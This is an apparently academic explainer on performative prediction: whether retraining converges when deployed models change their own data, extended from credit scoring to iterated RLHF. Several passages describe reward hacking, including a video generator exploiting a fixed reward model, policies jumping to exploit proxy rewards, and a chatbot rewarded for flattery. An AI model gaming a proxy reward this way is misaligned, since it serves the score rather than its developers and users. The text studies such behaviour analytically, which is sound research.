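# Do capable optimizers break the sensitivity bounds that retraining needs to converge?

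## Models that change the data they are trained on

Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that deals with models whose deployment changes the data their developers collect next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that makes the forecast wrong. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, proved that repeatedly retraining a model on data it has influenced converges if the loss is well behaved and the data shift only a little with each change of the model.

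That guarantee assumes that a small change in the retrained model causes only a small change in the response to it. A strong optimizer, such as a language model trained for thousands of steps to raise a score, may switch to quite different behaviour after a slight change in the score. It is unclear whether retraining still settles in that case, which matters because AI developers routinely retrain scores of this kind.

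### A lender and its borrowers

A bank fits a model to its records of past loans. Each record holds some features of the borrower (income, open credit lines, payment history) and an outcome, default or repayment. The bank then uses the model's predictions to decide who gets a loan and at what rate, and its records change for two reasons. Perdomo and colleagues describe the simpler one. An applicant with a high predicted risk gets a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, so the prediction helps cause the default. The bank could deal with this by predicting default separately for each interest rate. The second reason is harder to fix, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Applicants learn what the bank rewards and change their features, so the old correlation between features and default no longer holds.

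Lenders in Nairobi described borrowers changing their behaviour to get more credit in interviews for *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026). A data scientist at a large bank said that customers could raise their credit limits by using their accounts more often, so the bank added features that cap the rise. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measures how much such behaviour can harm predictions, using a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app imitated digital credit products and paid participants for looking like, for example, high earners. When participants were told the decision rule, standard models lost an average of 23% of their predictive performance.

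The usual remedy is to retrain, or refit, the model on data that appeared after the bank deployed the last version. One large bank in the Nairobi study did this every month for its models of existing customers. Björkegren and colleagues call secrecy plus periodic refitting the "industry approach", and they note that the back and forth is not guaranteed to end. In their simulations, the approach sometimes converged slowly and sometimes did not converge at all.

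### The basic terms

The parameters of a model are θ, one record is z, and the loss is ℓ(z; θ), a number that grows as the model's prediction for that record gets worse. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on records drawn from the distribution D.

The *distribution map* assigns to each deployed model θ the distribution D(θ) of data that model produces. For simplicity, the map has no memory, so the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever the bank deployed before. It also leaves out every other cause of change, such as a recession. The *responder* is whoever adapts to the deployed model, whether people, firms or a trained policy. A *best response* is one that exactly maximises the responder's payoff, given the deployed model.

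*Performative risk* is the loss of a model on the data that it itself brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

*Repeated risk minimization* is the exact form of refitting. Each new model minimises expected loss on the data the previous one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

A *stable point* is a model that is already the best fit to the data it brings about, so refitting returns the same model:

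θ′ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ′))

A *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest loss once its own effect on the data counts:

the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

The last two formulas look similar, but in the one for a stable point the data stay fixed while the developer compares models, and in the one for an optimum the data change with each model. A toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to the lender with convenient numbers, shows the difference. Applicants fall into two groups. The model predicts a default rate of 1/2 + θ for the riskier group and 1/2 − θ for the safer one. The true rates are 1/2 + (0.2 + 0.2θ) and 1/2 − (0.2 + 0.2θ), where 0.2θ is the effect of making loans more expensive for the riskier group and cheaper for the safer one.

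Repeatedly refitting under squared loss from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, and so on towards the stable point, 0.25. There the bank predicts that 75% of the riskier group will default, and 75% do. The average loss is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the bank predicts 83% and about 77% default. The prediction is too high, but the loss is slightly lower than at the stable point (0.183 against 0.1875) because outcomes are easier to predict when the default rate is further from 50%. The bank lowers its loss by making its riskier customers default more often, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning.

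### How far the data move, and how far the fit follows

Three numbers govern whether refitting settles. *Sensitivity*, ε, describes the responder. It is the largest shift in the data per unit change in the model:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models

W₁, the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if both are treated as heaps of sand, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. In a common model of gaming, described in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), every applicant facing a linear score with weights θ changes their features from x to x − εθ. If the bank changes one weight by 0.1, each applicant's features move by 0.1ε, so the bound holds.

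The sensitivity bound fails in another small example from Perdomo and colleagues, where the outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. The models 0.499 and 0.501 differ by 0.002 but their data differ by 1, a ratio of 500. Closer pairs give ratios without limit, so no finite ε exists. There is no stable point either, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce a drawing by Herbert Simon from the 1950s that shows why. It plots the outcome against the prediction inside a square. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must cross the diagonal, where outcome and prediction agree, but a curve with a jump can miss it. Farina and Perdomo handle such cases with a *stable mixture*, a random choice among several models such that no single fixed model would have done better on the data the mixture produced.

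Farina and Perdomo argue that jumps are common in practice because institutions act on cutoffs. In Wisconsin's public schools, for instance, a pupil's chance of graduating changes abruptly at the predicted score below which pupils get extra help. The graduation rate across all pupils need not jump, though. If scores are spread smoothly around the cutoff, a small change in the model moves only a few pupils across it. Jumps can therefore average out across a population, but they would remain in full if the data came from a single responder.

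The other two numbers describe the loss. The risk is like a bowl over the space of models, with the best fit at the bottom. *Strong convexity*, γ, is a lower bound on how sharply the bowl curves upward around its minimum. *Joint smoothness*, β, is an upper bound on how fast the gradient, the slope of the bowl, changes with the model or with the data. New data tilt the bowl and move its bottom, which moves farther when the bowl is shallower. For the squared loss (z − θ)², the gradient is 2(θ − z), so γ and β are both 2, and the best fit, which is the mean of the data, moves exactly as far as that mean does. A loss that is linear in θ has no curvature, so even a tiny change in slope from negative to positive moves its minimum from one end of the allowed range to the other.

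A unit change in the model moves the data by at most ε and the next fit by at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges when εβ/γ is below one.

### A proxy reward and the policy trained on it

The second loop comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models towards what people prefer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe the repeated version in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy, which is the language model in training, generates two answers to each of many prompts, and judges mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model R to these judgements, using 1/(1 + exp(R(second) − R(first))) as the predicted probability that the first answer wins. They then train the policy to produce answers with high R, collect fresh pairs from the new policy, refit the reward model, and repeat the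 process.

The reward model's score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that developers train a policy to maximise in place of what they want. An *exploit* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but badly on what the proxy stands for. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a benchmark score for the amount of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28. The generator was producing videos outside the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful. To address this, they continually refitted the reward model on the generator's current output.

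Wolf and colleagues observe that this loop fits the framework of performative prediction. In that framework, the policy is the responder, not the model, even though users eventually talk to it.

| Part | Lender | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Credit model | Reward model |
| Responder | Applicants | Policy trained to maximise the reward |
| Data after deployment | New applications and repayments | New outputs with judgements |
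| Refitting | New credit model on recent loans | New reward model on recent outputs |

Wolf and colleagues add that the distribution map in this loop is generally not ε-sensitive, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. This suspicion is central to the subject, but they offer it as a remark and neither prove it nor measure ε.

Loan applicants rarely know a model's parameters, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that applicants may take years to adapt. A policy in training, by contrast, receives a score for every output it tries, and in the video experiment the generator also received the gradient of the reward.

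Wolf and colleagues' training procedure differs from the one in the theory in several ways. Repeated risk minimization uses only the newest data, but they got their best results by keeping the judgements from all rounds. They also tried starting each policy from its predecessor, which makes the response depend on history, so the distribution map is no longer memoryless. The policy also never gives an exact best response, because training stops after a set number of steps and a KL penalty discourages moving away from the starting policy. The penalty acts like a *temperature*, τ, which measures how randomly a responder chooses among actions of unequal value. When τ is zero, the responder always takes the best action.

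In lending, a model's decisions can change the labels themselves, since a high interest rate can turn a borrower who would have repaid into one who defaults. In reward modelling, a new policy changes which outputs the judges see but, as long as the judges are consistent, not their verdict on any given output. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore treats the problem as a shift in inputs combined with a reward model that cannot represent the judges exactly. If some setting of the reward model matched the judges exactly, it would remain a best fit whatever the policy generated, so a jump in the policy's behaviour would not require a different setting. The harm from a jump therefore depends on the reward model's errors as well as on ε.

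Many developers also do not refit by minimising a loss. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a family of language models, engineers audit the policy's behaviour during training, look for new shortcuts, and repair the training environments that allowed them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a setup in which a second language model identifies new exploits during the run and adds penalties for them to the reward. In both loops, the model's behaviour changes how it is trained next, but the convergence theorem as stated does not cover them.

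### Four questions

Whether capable optimizers break the theory is really four questions:

1. Does a strong optimizer's response jump when the score changes slightly?
2. Can developers limit the jump?
3. Does refitting fail to converge when nobody limits it?
4. Is convergence what matters?

Retraining can converge even when sensitivity is unbounded. Suppose the data sit at 0.3 when θ is at least one half and at 0.1 otherwise. The jump at one half makes sensitivity unbounded, but refitting under squared loss from θ = 0.8 goes to 0.3, then to 0.1, and stays there. The jump does not prevent convergence because θ stays below one half after the first refit. Convergence also does not guarantee a good model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which refitting converges to a unique stable point that has the highest performative risk of any available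 model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related worry, that a proxy and a policy that adapt to each other without any outside check can collapse into shortcuts that serve neither users nor developers. Such a loop might still pass every test of stability.

Theorems bear most directly on the third question. They cover every responder that meets their assumptions, and counterexamples show which assumptions a general proof needs, but neither shows whether a particular trained policy meets them. In experiments, researchers can vary the optimizer's strength and run the loop under controlled conditions, but the setup is artificial. Wolf and colleagues used a 410-million-parameter policy, which is small by current standards, and a larger reward model in place of human judges. They ran four rounds, enough to see a gap narrow but too few to establish convergence.

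Field observations show how people respond to a model when the outcome matters to them, but they rarely isolate the model's effect. A lender, for example, sees data from only one deployed model at a time, while prices, competitors and seasons also change. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Such a record would cover only the models someone had tried, and collecting it could be very expensive or even unethical.

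## What the convergence theorem proves, and how it fails

Write G(θ) for the model that a developer gets by refitting on the data that θ brought about. Perdomo and colleagues assume a γ-strongly convex, β-jointly smooth loss and a distribution map with sensitivity ε. They prove that for every pair of models θ and φ

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

So if two banks in identical markets deploy different models and each refits once, the new models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the old ones. When ε is below γ/β, that factor is below one. There is then exactly one stable point θ′, and refitting approaches it from any starting model:

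‖θₜ − θ′‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ′‖

This is a linear rate, meaning that each refit removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. Cutting the distance to a thousandth takes up to 10 refits if the factor εβ/γ is 0.5, 66 if it is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99. A bank that refits every month would need up to five and a half years at 0.9. The number of refits grows like 1/(1 − εβ/γ), without limit as the factor nears one (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*).

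The theorem holds even if the developer doesn't know the distribution map and the model can't predict perfectly. But the sensitivity bound has to hold for every pair of models, however different, and each refit has to use the whole distribution, which amounts to infinite data. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is below γ/2β, half the original limit, refitting will with high probability reach a small neighbourhood of the stable point and stay there. Their proof requires a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of values in each record.

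### Why refitting contracts

The proof analyzes the slope of the risk on the data D(θ) in two ways. It evaluates this slope at G(φ), the model that best fits the other data set, D(φ).

The loss on D(θ) is lowest at G(θ), where its slope is zero. Strong convexity means the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from G(θ), so at G(φ) it is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.

Smoothness and sensitivity together limit the slope of the loss on D(θ) at G(φ). On D(φ), the slope at G(φ) is zero because G(φ) minimizes the loss there, so any slope on D(θ) must come from the change in the data. Moving one record by a distance d changes its gradient by at most βd, and the sensitivity bound limits the average move to ε‖θ − φ‖, so the slope is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.

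Putting the two limits together gives

γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖

and dividing by γ gives the first inequality. (If the best fit lies at the edge of the allowed range, the slope there may not be zero, but no allowed direction leads downhill and the same inequality follows.)

Banach's fixed-point theorem then shows that retraining converges to a single point if refitting shrinks the distance between any two models by a factor ρ below one. The second refit moves the model at most ρ times as far as the first, the third at most ρ² times as far, and so on. The total distance is finite, so the models converge to a point that refitting leaves unchanged. There cannot be two such points, because refitting would have to leave both in place and also bring them closer together.

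Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a shorter version of the proof that needs only half of the joint smoothness assumption. It requires a bound on how fast the gradient changes with the data, but not on how fast the gradient changes with the model.

### Overcorrection and runaway growth

The simplest case has one parameter θ and the loss ½(θ − z)², for which β and γ are both 1. Suppose every data point is z = a + sθ, where θ is the current parameter. The best fit is then that same value, so each refit returns a + sθ. The sensitivity ε is |s|, and so is the factor εβ/γ. The table starts from θ = 0 with a = 1.

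| s | Stable point | First five refits | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.938 | Steady approach |
| −0.9 | 0.526 | 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.181, 0.837 | Shrinking swings |
| −1.2 | 0.455 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488, 1.586 | Growing swings |
| 1.2 | −5 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.368, 7.442 | Runaway growth |

Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by s. In the last two rows, a stable point exists, but each refit increases any distance from it by 20%.

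The sign of s determines how refitting fails. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives an everyday example of each sign. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers crowd onto it, so the prediction defeats itself and s is negative. When a platform expects viewers to watch certain videos, it displays them prominently and viewers watch them, so the prediction fulfils itself and s is positive. Refitting fails when s is below −1 because each refit overcorrects for the last one, and when s is above 1 because each refit pushes the outcome further ahead of the model's prediction.

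Sensitivity measures only how far the data move, so it does not distinguish runaway growth from overcorrection. The distinction still matters to a developer, because the two problems need different remedies. Moving only part of the way to each new fit can stop the swings caused by overcorrection, but not runaway growth. Limiting the model to a fixed range can stop the growth, but not the swings. If θ must stay between −10 and 10, the runaway case climbs to 10 and stops, because the data then sit at 13 and 10 is the closest allowed model. The overcorrecting case ends up jumping between 10 and −10 forever.

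### Dropping one condition at a time

Perdomo and colleagues show with counterexamples that refitting can fail if any one of the three conditions is missing.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weakly the data respond to the model. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with β > 0 and θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ, with ε = 0.001. If the developer deploys θ = 0.5, the outcome is 0.0005, so the loss rises with θ and the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome −0.001, so the loss falls with θ and the best fit is 1. Refitting then alternates between −1 and 1, although 0 is a stable point. With a small penalty, (α/2)θ², added to the loss, each refit instead returns −(εβ/α) times the deployed θ, so retraining converges to 0 if α exceeds εβ.

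This gap in the theorem affects ordinary models. Log loss, the usual choice for predicting default and for fitting reward models to pairwise judgements, is convex but not strongly convex, because it flattens where the model is confident and right. Perdomo and colleagues had to add a quadratic penalty to it in their credit simulation.

The counterexample for smoothness uses a loss with a kink:

C · max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)²

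The outcome is again εθ. If C is large, the best fit is the model closest to 1 that brings yθ down to −1. With ε = 0.1, deploying θ = 2 makes the outcome 0.2, and the best fit is −5. Deploying −5 makes the outcome −0.5, and the best fit is 2 again. The gradient jumps at the kink, so a tiny movement of the data across the kink can change the gradient sharply.

The remaining condition is low sensitivity. The counterexample is the linear case above with s at 1 or more. At exactly 1, every refit adds 1 to the model, so there is no stable point.

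A jump in the data is the extreme case of high sensitivity. In the threshold example from the previous section, the outcome is 1 when θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. Under squared loss, refitting from θ = 0.8 gives 0, then 1, and keeps alternating forever. Each of these models predicts the opposite of what happens, so its loss is 1, the highest possible. The performative optimum is θ = ½, with a loss of 0.25, but refitting never reaches it.

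Smoothing out the jump does not necessarily make retraining converge. Suppose the outcome falls from 1 to 0 along a straight ramp centred on one half and 0.2 wide. Sensitivity is now finite, at 5, and θ = ½ is a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that a stable point exists whenever ε is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the range of models is closed and bounded. But refitting from 0.55 gives 0.25, then alternates endlessly between 1 and 0, as it did with the jump. To guarantee convergence from every start, the ramp would have to be more than 1 wide, wider than the whole range of models.

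A proxy reward can produce the same pattern. One example is a reward model that scores answers only by length, with a weight w, when the judges prefer medium-length answers. If w is even slightly positive, a policy that maximises the score exactly writes the longest answers it can. The judges prefer the shorter answer in each pair, so refitting makes w negative. The policy then writes the shortest answers it can, the judges prefer the longer ones, and w becomes positive again. The cycle occurs only if the policy jumps when w changes sign and the reward model is too crude to represent the judges' preference.

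### Convergence beyond the bound

Perdomo and colleagues call their result tight, but their counterexample for high sensitivity covers only losses with β = γ. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives one for any values of the constants. Its loss is (γ/2)‖θ − (β/γ)z‖² and its data scatter around εθ, so each refit multiplies θ by exactly εβ/γ. No proof from the same assumptions can therefore establish faster convergence or a higher limit on ε.

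That describes the worst case, meaning that some problem beyond the bound fails to converge, but many others may converge. One reason is that sensitivity measures the largest possible response in any direction, while refitting fails only if responses feed back on themselves. Suppose a model has two parameters, with the data for the first at 1 + 3θ₂ and the data for the second always at 1. Under squared loss, εβ/γ is 3, far above the limit. Yet refitting from (0, 0) gives (1, 1), then (4, 1), and stays there, because the second parameter affects the first but the first doesn't affect the second. For finite-dimensional linear problems like this one, Hardt states that refitting converges from every starting point if and only if the spectral radius of the response is below one. The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue, which determines how much the response grows over many repetitions,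 and it is zero in this example.

Another reason is that the model may not affect some of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers a mixture in which a share α of the data comes from a source that the model does not affect. This lowers the contraction factor to (1 − α)εβ/γ. In the runaway case with s = 1.2, making a quarter of the data independent of the model would lower the factor to 0.9, which is enough for convergence.

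The conditions may also hold near one stable point but not everywhere. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study a squared-error problem with several separate equilibria, so no theorem can guarantee convergence to the same point from every start. They still prove convergence to the equilibrium at 0 from any start within 0.21 of it. In simulation the true limit was about 0.23, only slightly larger than the proven one.

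A high ε is therefore a warning that a loop may fail. Showing that it does fail takes more evidence, such as the direction of the response and the starting point. If refitting fails, another method might still find a stable point, but Anagnostides and colleagues prove that beyond the bound, finding one can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. Farina and Perdomo avoid that obstacle only by accepting a stable mixture instead.

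Developers can rarely choose ε, but they can raise γ by adding a penalty on large parameters. In the runaway case, adding ¼θ² to the loss changes each refit from 1 + 1.2θ to (1 + 1.2θ)/1.5. Starting from 0, the successive models are then 0.67, 1.2 and 1.63, and they approach 3.33. Hardt proves that if the response is linear, a large enough penalty makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is.

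The drawback is that the loop settles at θ = 3.33, whereas the stable point for the original loss is −5. The data sit at 5 when θ = 3.33, so the model is wrong by a third. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization of this kind can remove the meaningful equilibria. Hardt's partial answer is to calculate the original stable point from two refits. In the unpenalised runaway case, the first three models are 0, 1 and 2.2. The second move is 1.2 times the first, so s is 1.2, a is 1, and the stable point is 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5. A developer could deploy that model directly instead of refitting further. The calculation assumes a linear response, and it would give a meaningless answer for a responder that jumps.

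### How far a stable point can be from the optimum

Convergence would be worth more if the stable point were also a good model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point θ′ and every performative optimum θ* satisfy

‖θ* − θ′‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ

where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. The argument weighs a cost against a benefit. Let d be the distance between the two models. On the data that the stable point brings about, switching to the optimum raises the loss by at least (γ/2)d², because the stable point is the best fit there. The optimum can make up for this only by moving the data, and that lowers its loss by at most L_zεd. Since the optimum has to come out at least as well overall, (γ/2)d² is at most L_zεd, and the bound follows.

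In the earlier example of a lender with two groups of borrowers, the stable point was 0.25 and the optimum was 1/3, so they were 0.083 apart. In that example, ε is 0.2, γ is 2, and L_z is 1 if θ stays between 0 and 0.5, as it must for the predictions to be valid probabilities. The bound on the distance is then 0.2, which is loose but still informative because θ can vary by at most 0.5.

With a larger ε the bound may be wider than the whole range of models. Perdomo and colleagues' bound on the extra loss at the stable point, 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ, deteriorates even faster because it contains ε². (L_θ is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the model.)

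Miller and colleagues built their example, in which refitting converges to the worst model, to show how little such bounds may guarantee. Every data point z equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.8 and θ between −1 and 1, each refit multiplies θ by 0.8, so the theorem applies and refitting converges to 0. But the performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest at 0. A developer who starts at θ = 1 has a loss of −0.3, which rises to −0.192 after one refit and −0.123 after two, and approaches zero. The distance bound is 1.6, but every allowed model is within 1 of the stable point, so the bound excludes none of them. Refitting converges to the worst model whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. Below γ/2β, the same stable point is the performative optimum.

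## Why an optimizer's response can jump

Even a perfect optimizer can respond smoothly. In the credit simulation that Perdomo and colleagues built from the records of 18,357 borrowers, every applicant finds the exact best response, and the data still shift gradually with the model. An applicant who changes their features from x to x′ receives the payoff

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε)

The first term is the benefit of a lower predicted risk, and the second is the cost of the change. Each further unit of change brings the same benefit but adds more cost than the last, so the applicant stops when the added cost equals the added benefit, at x′ = x − εθ. This is the gradual response from the first section, so ε, which sets how easily applicants can change their features, is also the sensitivity of the distribution map.

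The applicant's payoff curves down from a peak, and its curvature of 1/ε limits how far a change in the model can move that peak. If the payoff has no curvature, or has a discontinuity, the peak can jump a long way.

### Cutoffs

When a bank only accepts or rejects applicants, their payoff jumps at the cutoff. Suppose credit scores run from 0 to 1, the bank accepts everyone at or above a cutoff θ, and acceptance is worth the effort of raising a score by at most 0.2. An applicant at 0.45 who faces a cutoff of 0.64 raises her score to exactly 0.64. If the cutoff is 0.66, she stays at 0.45. A change of 0.02 in the cutoff therefore changes her response by 0.19, and the ratio of the change in response to the change in cutoff grows without limit as the two cutoffs approach 0.65 from either side.

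Perfect responders in this model either move exactly to the cutoff or don't move at all. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Proposition 1) that perfect responders cannot turn one continuous distribution of features into a different continuous distribution if the cost of changing features is continuous, zero for no change, and higher for larger changes. If any of them respond, they leave a crowd exactly at the cutoff and an empty stretch below it. Real data on credit scores, for example, do not show this pattern. Differences in cost between applicants would not remove the crowd, because an applicant's cost affects whether they move but not where they move to.

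A crowd at the cutoff does not by itself make sensitivity infinite, because Proposition 1 describes the data under one cutoff and sensitivity compares the data under two. Suppose the original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the bank raises its cutoff from 0.60 to 0.61. The 19% of applicants between 0.41 and 0.60 move 0.01 farther than before. The 1% between 0.40 and 0.41 give up, so their scores fall back by about 0.2. Each group adds about 0.002 to the earth mover's distance, and dividing the total by the 0.01 change in cutoff gives a sensitivity of about 0.4. Each applicant's response jumps, but the jumps happen at different cutoffs and average out.

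Individual jumps don't average out if many applicants give up at the same cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues give an example in which raising a score from x to x′ costs x′² − x² and acceptance is worth 1. No one then loses by reaching a cutoff of 1. If the bank raises the cutoff to 1.0001, the 1.4% of applicants with the lowest scores give up, and their scores fall by almost 1. The data shift about 140 times as far as the cutoff did. For a cutoff of 1.000001 the ratio is about 1,400, and it grows without limit as the change in cutoff shrinks, so no finite ε exists. Many applicants give up at once because raising a score from 0 to 0.01 costs almost nothing, so everyone who starts in that range faces nearly the same total cost.

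More complicated models add another kind of jump. If a classifier accepts two separate regions of feature space, a small change in the classifier can alter which region is nearer to an applicant, who then moves toward the other one to be accepted. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) describes the best response as typically discontinuous in all but the simplest cases. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) states that an exact formula is available for a linear classifier with a squared-distance cost, and that researchers usually approximate other cases by replacing the accept-or-reject payoff with a differentiable one. Simulations that use this approximation may make responses look smoother than they are.

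### Stable points that vanish

Perfect responses to a cutoff can keep refitting from settling even when sensitivity is finite. In this example, scores are still evenly spread, and an applicant's chance of repaying equals their original score. The bank refits by choosing the cutoff that would have produced the fewest wrong decisions.

If everyone games the cutoff, a cutoff of 0.6 is stable. The applicants who end up at the cutoff had original scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and repay half the time, so the bank gains nothing by rejecting them. It also gains nothing by lowering the cutoff slightly, because no applicants remain just below it.

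Now suppose a few randomly chosen applicants never change their features. Those who remain between 0.5 and 0.6 repay 55% of the time, so the bank does better with a lower cutoff. But at a cutoff of 0.5, the crowd comes from scores between 0.3 and 0.5 and repays only 40% of the time, so the bank does better with a cutoff just high enough to exclude the crowd. Every other cutoff has one of these two problems, so no cutoff is stable.

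Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for thresholds on a single feature, a stable point exists if everyone is strategic or if nobody is, but not for any mixture of the two. With a mixture, repeated refitting moves the cutoff back and forth between the one that would be best without gaming and a higher one. In their simulation, the swings were large even when a very small share of applicants was non-strategic.

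This result is consistent with the convergence theorem, which applies only to strongly convex losses. Sensitivity in the example is at most 0.4, but the loss is the number of wrong decisions, which is not strongly convex.

### Noisy responses

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a different model of behaviour, *noisy response*. Each applicant perceives the model as θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ and responds perfectly to what they perceive, so some overshoot the cutoff and others stop short. This fits the field experiment in Kenya, where participants who knew the decision rule mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction but by very different amounts.

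Under this model, the data can shift only gradually. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that

TV(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖/(2σ)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the share of the data that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The argument is short. An applicant's response depends only on their original features and on the model they perceive. The perceived models form a bell curve centred on θ, and two bell curves of width σ overlap almost completely if their centres are much less than σ apart. Since the perceptions barely differ, neither do the responses.

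If any two responses are at most M apart, the earth mover's distance is at most M times the total variation distance, so ε is at most M/(2σ). This limit grows without bound as σ goes to zero and the applicants become perfect responders again. Noise also restores a cutoff that is at least locally stable in populations where some people never respond, and in simulation it removed the large oscillations.

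The bound can require far more noise than necessary. With M = 1 and β/γ = 2, the convergence theorem requires ε below 0.5, so σ would have to exceed 1, the entire range of scores. But the evenly spread applicants above had a sensitivity of 0.4 with no noise. The bound is loose for them because it covers every population, including one in which everybody jumps at the same cutoff.

### Policies as responders

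When a single policy is trained on a reward, there may be no other responders to average out its jumps. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) studies the map from a reward function to its optimal policy. The policy picks an action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A reward t steps ahead counts λᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor λ is below one. The value of an action is the total discounted reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards.

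Values change smoothly with the reward. If each reward changes by at most r, each value changes by at most r + λr + λ²r + …, which is r/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9, changing rewards by 0.01 changes values by at most 0.1.

The optimal policy, however, depends only on which action has the highest value, and that can change abruptly. Xu proves that the policy is continuous wherever the best action is unique in every state and remains unique for all nearby rewards. With a finite list of actions, this means that the policy does not change at all for small enough changes in the reward. Where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the single best action. The proof raises the value of one tied action by δ and derives a reward function that produces the new values. This function differs from the original by at most (1 + λ)δ. A policy that splits its choices evenly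 between tied actions also jumps when one of them becomes the single best. Half of its probability moves if two actions were tied, and 90% moves if ten were.

Xu argues that ties are common in training language models because rewards leave much unspecified. For instance, a reward for correct final answers is the same for every correct solution, long or short. If developers add any penalty for length, however small, the shortest correct solution becomes the only optimum.

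A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, but when two scores are close, a small change in rewards can switch which answer is best. If the best action leads the runner-up by g in value, the policy is guaranteed to stay the same only while rewards change by less than g(1 − λ)/2. The convergence theorem also needs a bound for every pair of reward models, including pairs far apart. If two reward models have different best policies, a gradual change from one to the other must pass through a tie. An exact optimizer with finitely many behaviours therefore either behaves the same under every reward model or jumps somewhere. This confirms, for exact optimizers, the remark by Wolf and colleagues that the distribution map in RLHF is generally not ε-sensitive.

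### The corners of a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a geometric picture of the same problem. Each policy is represented by a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Together, these points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The expected total reward is a linear function of the coordinates, so finding the best policy is a linear programming problem, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also explains.

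A linear function on a polytope is highest at a corner, or along a whole edge or face if there is a tie. For example, a chatbot's policy could be a point in a square, where the horizontal axis is how often it answers correctly and the vertical axis is how often it flatters the user. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus t for flattery. If t is 0.001, the best corner is (1, 1), where the chatbot always answers correctly and always flatters. If t is −0.001, the best corner is (1, 0), where it still always answers correctly but never flatters. The policy moves the full length of an edge, although the highest achievable reward only falls from 1.001 to 1. On a disc, the best point would slide gradually round the rim as the reward changed, because the rim is curved.

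Karwowski and colleagues show a jump of this kind in an environment with two states and two actions. The fully trained policy stayed at one corner as the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward grew, then switched to another corner when the angle passed a threshold. They mainly use this geometric picture to explain why harder training on a fixed proxy can lower the true reward, as it did in 19.3% of their experiments. Sensitivity instead measures how the trained policy changes when the reward changes and the amount of training stays fixed.

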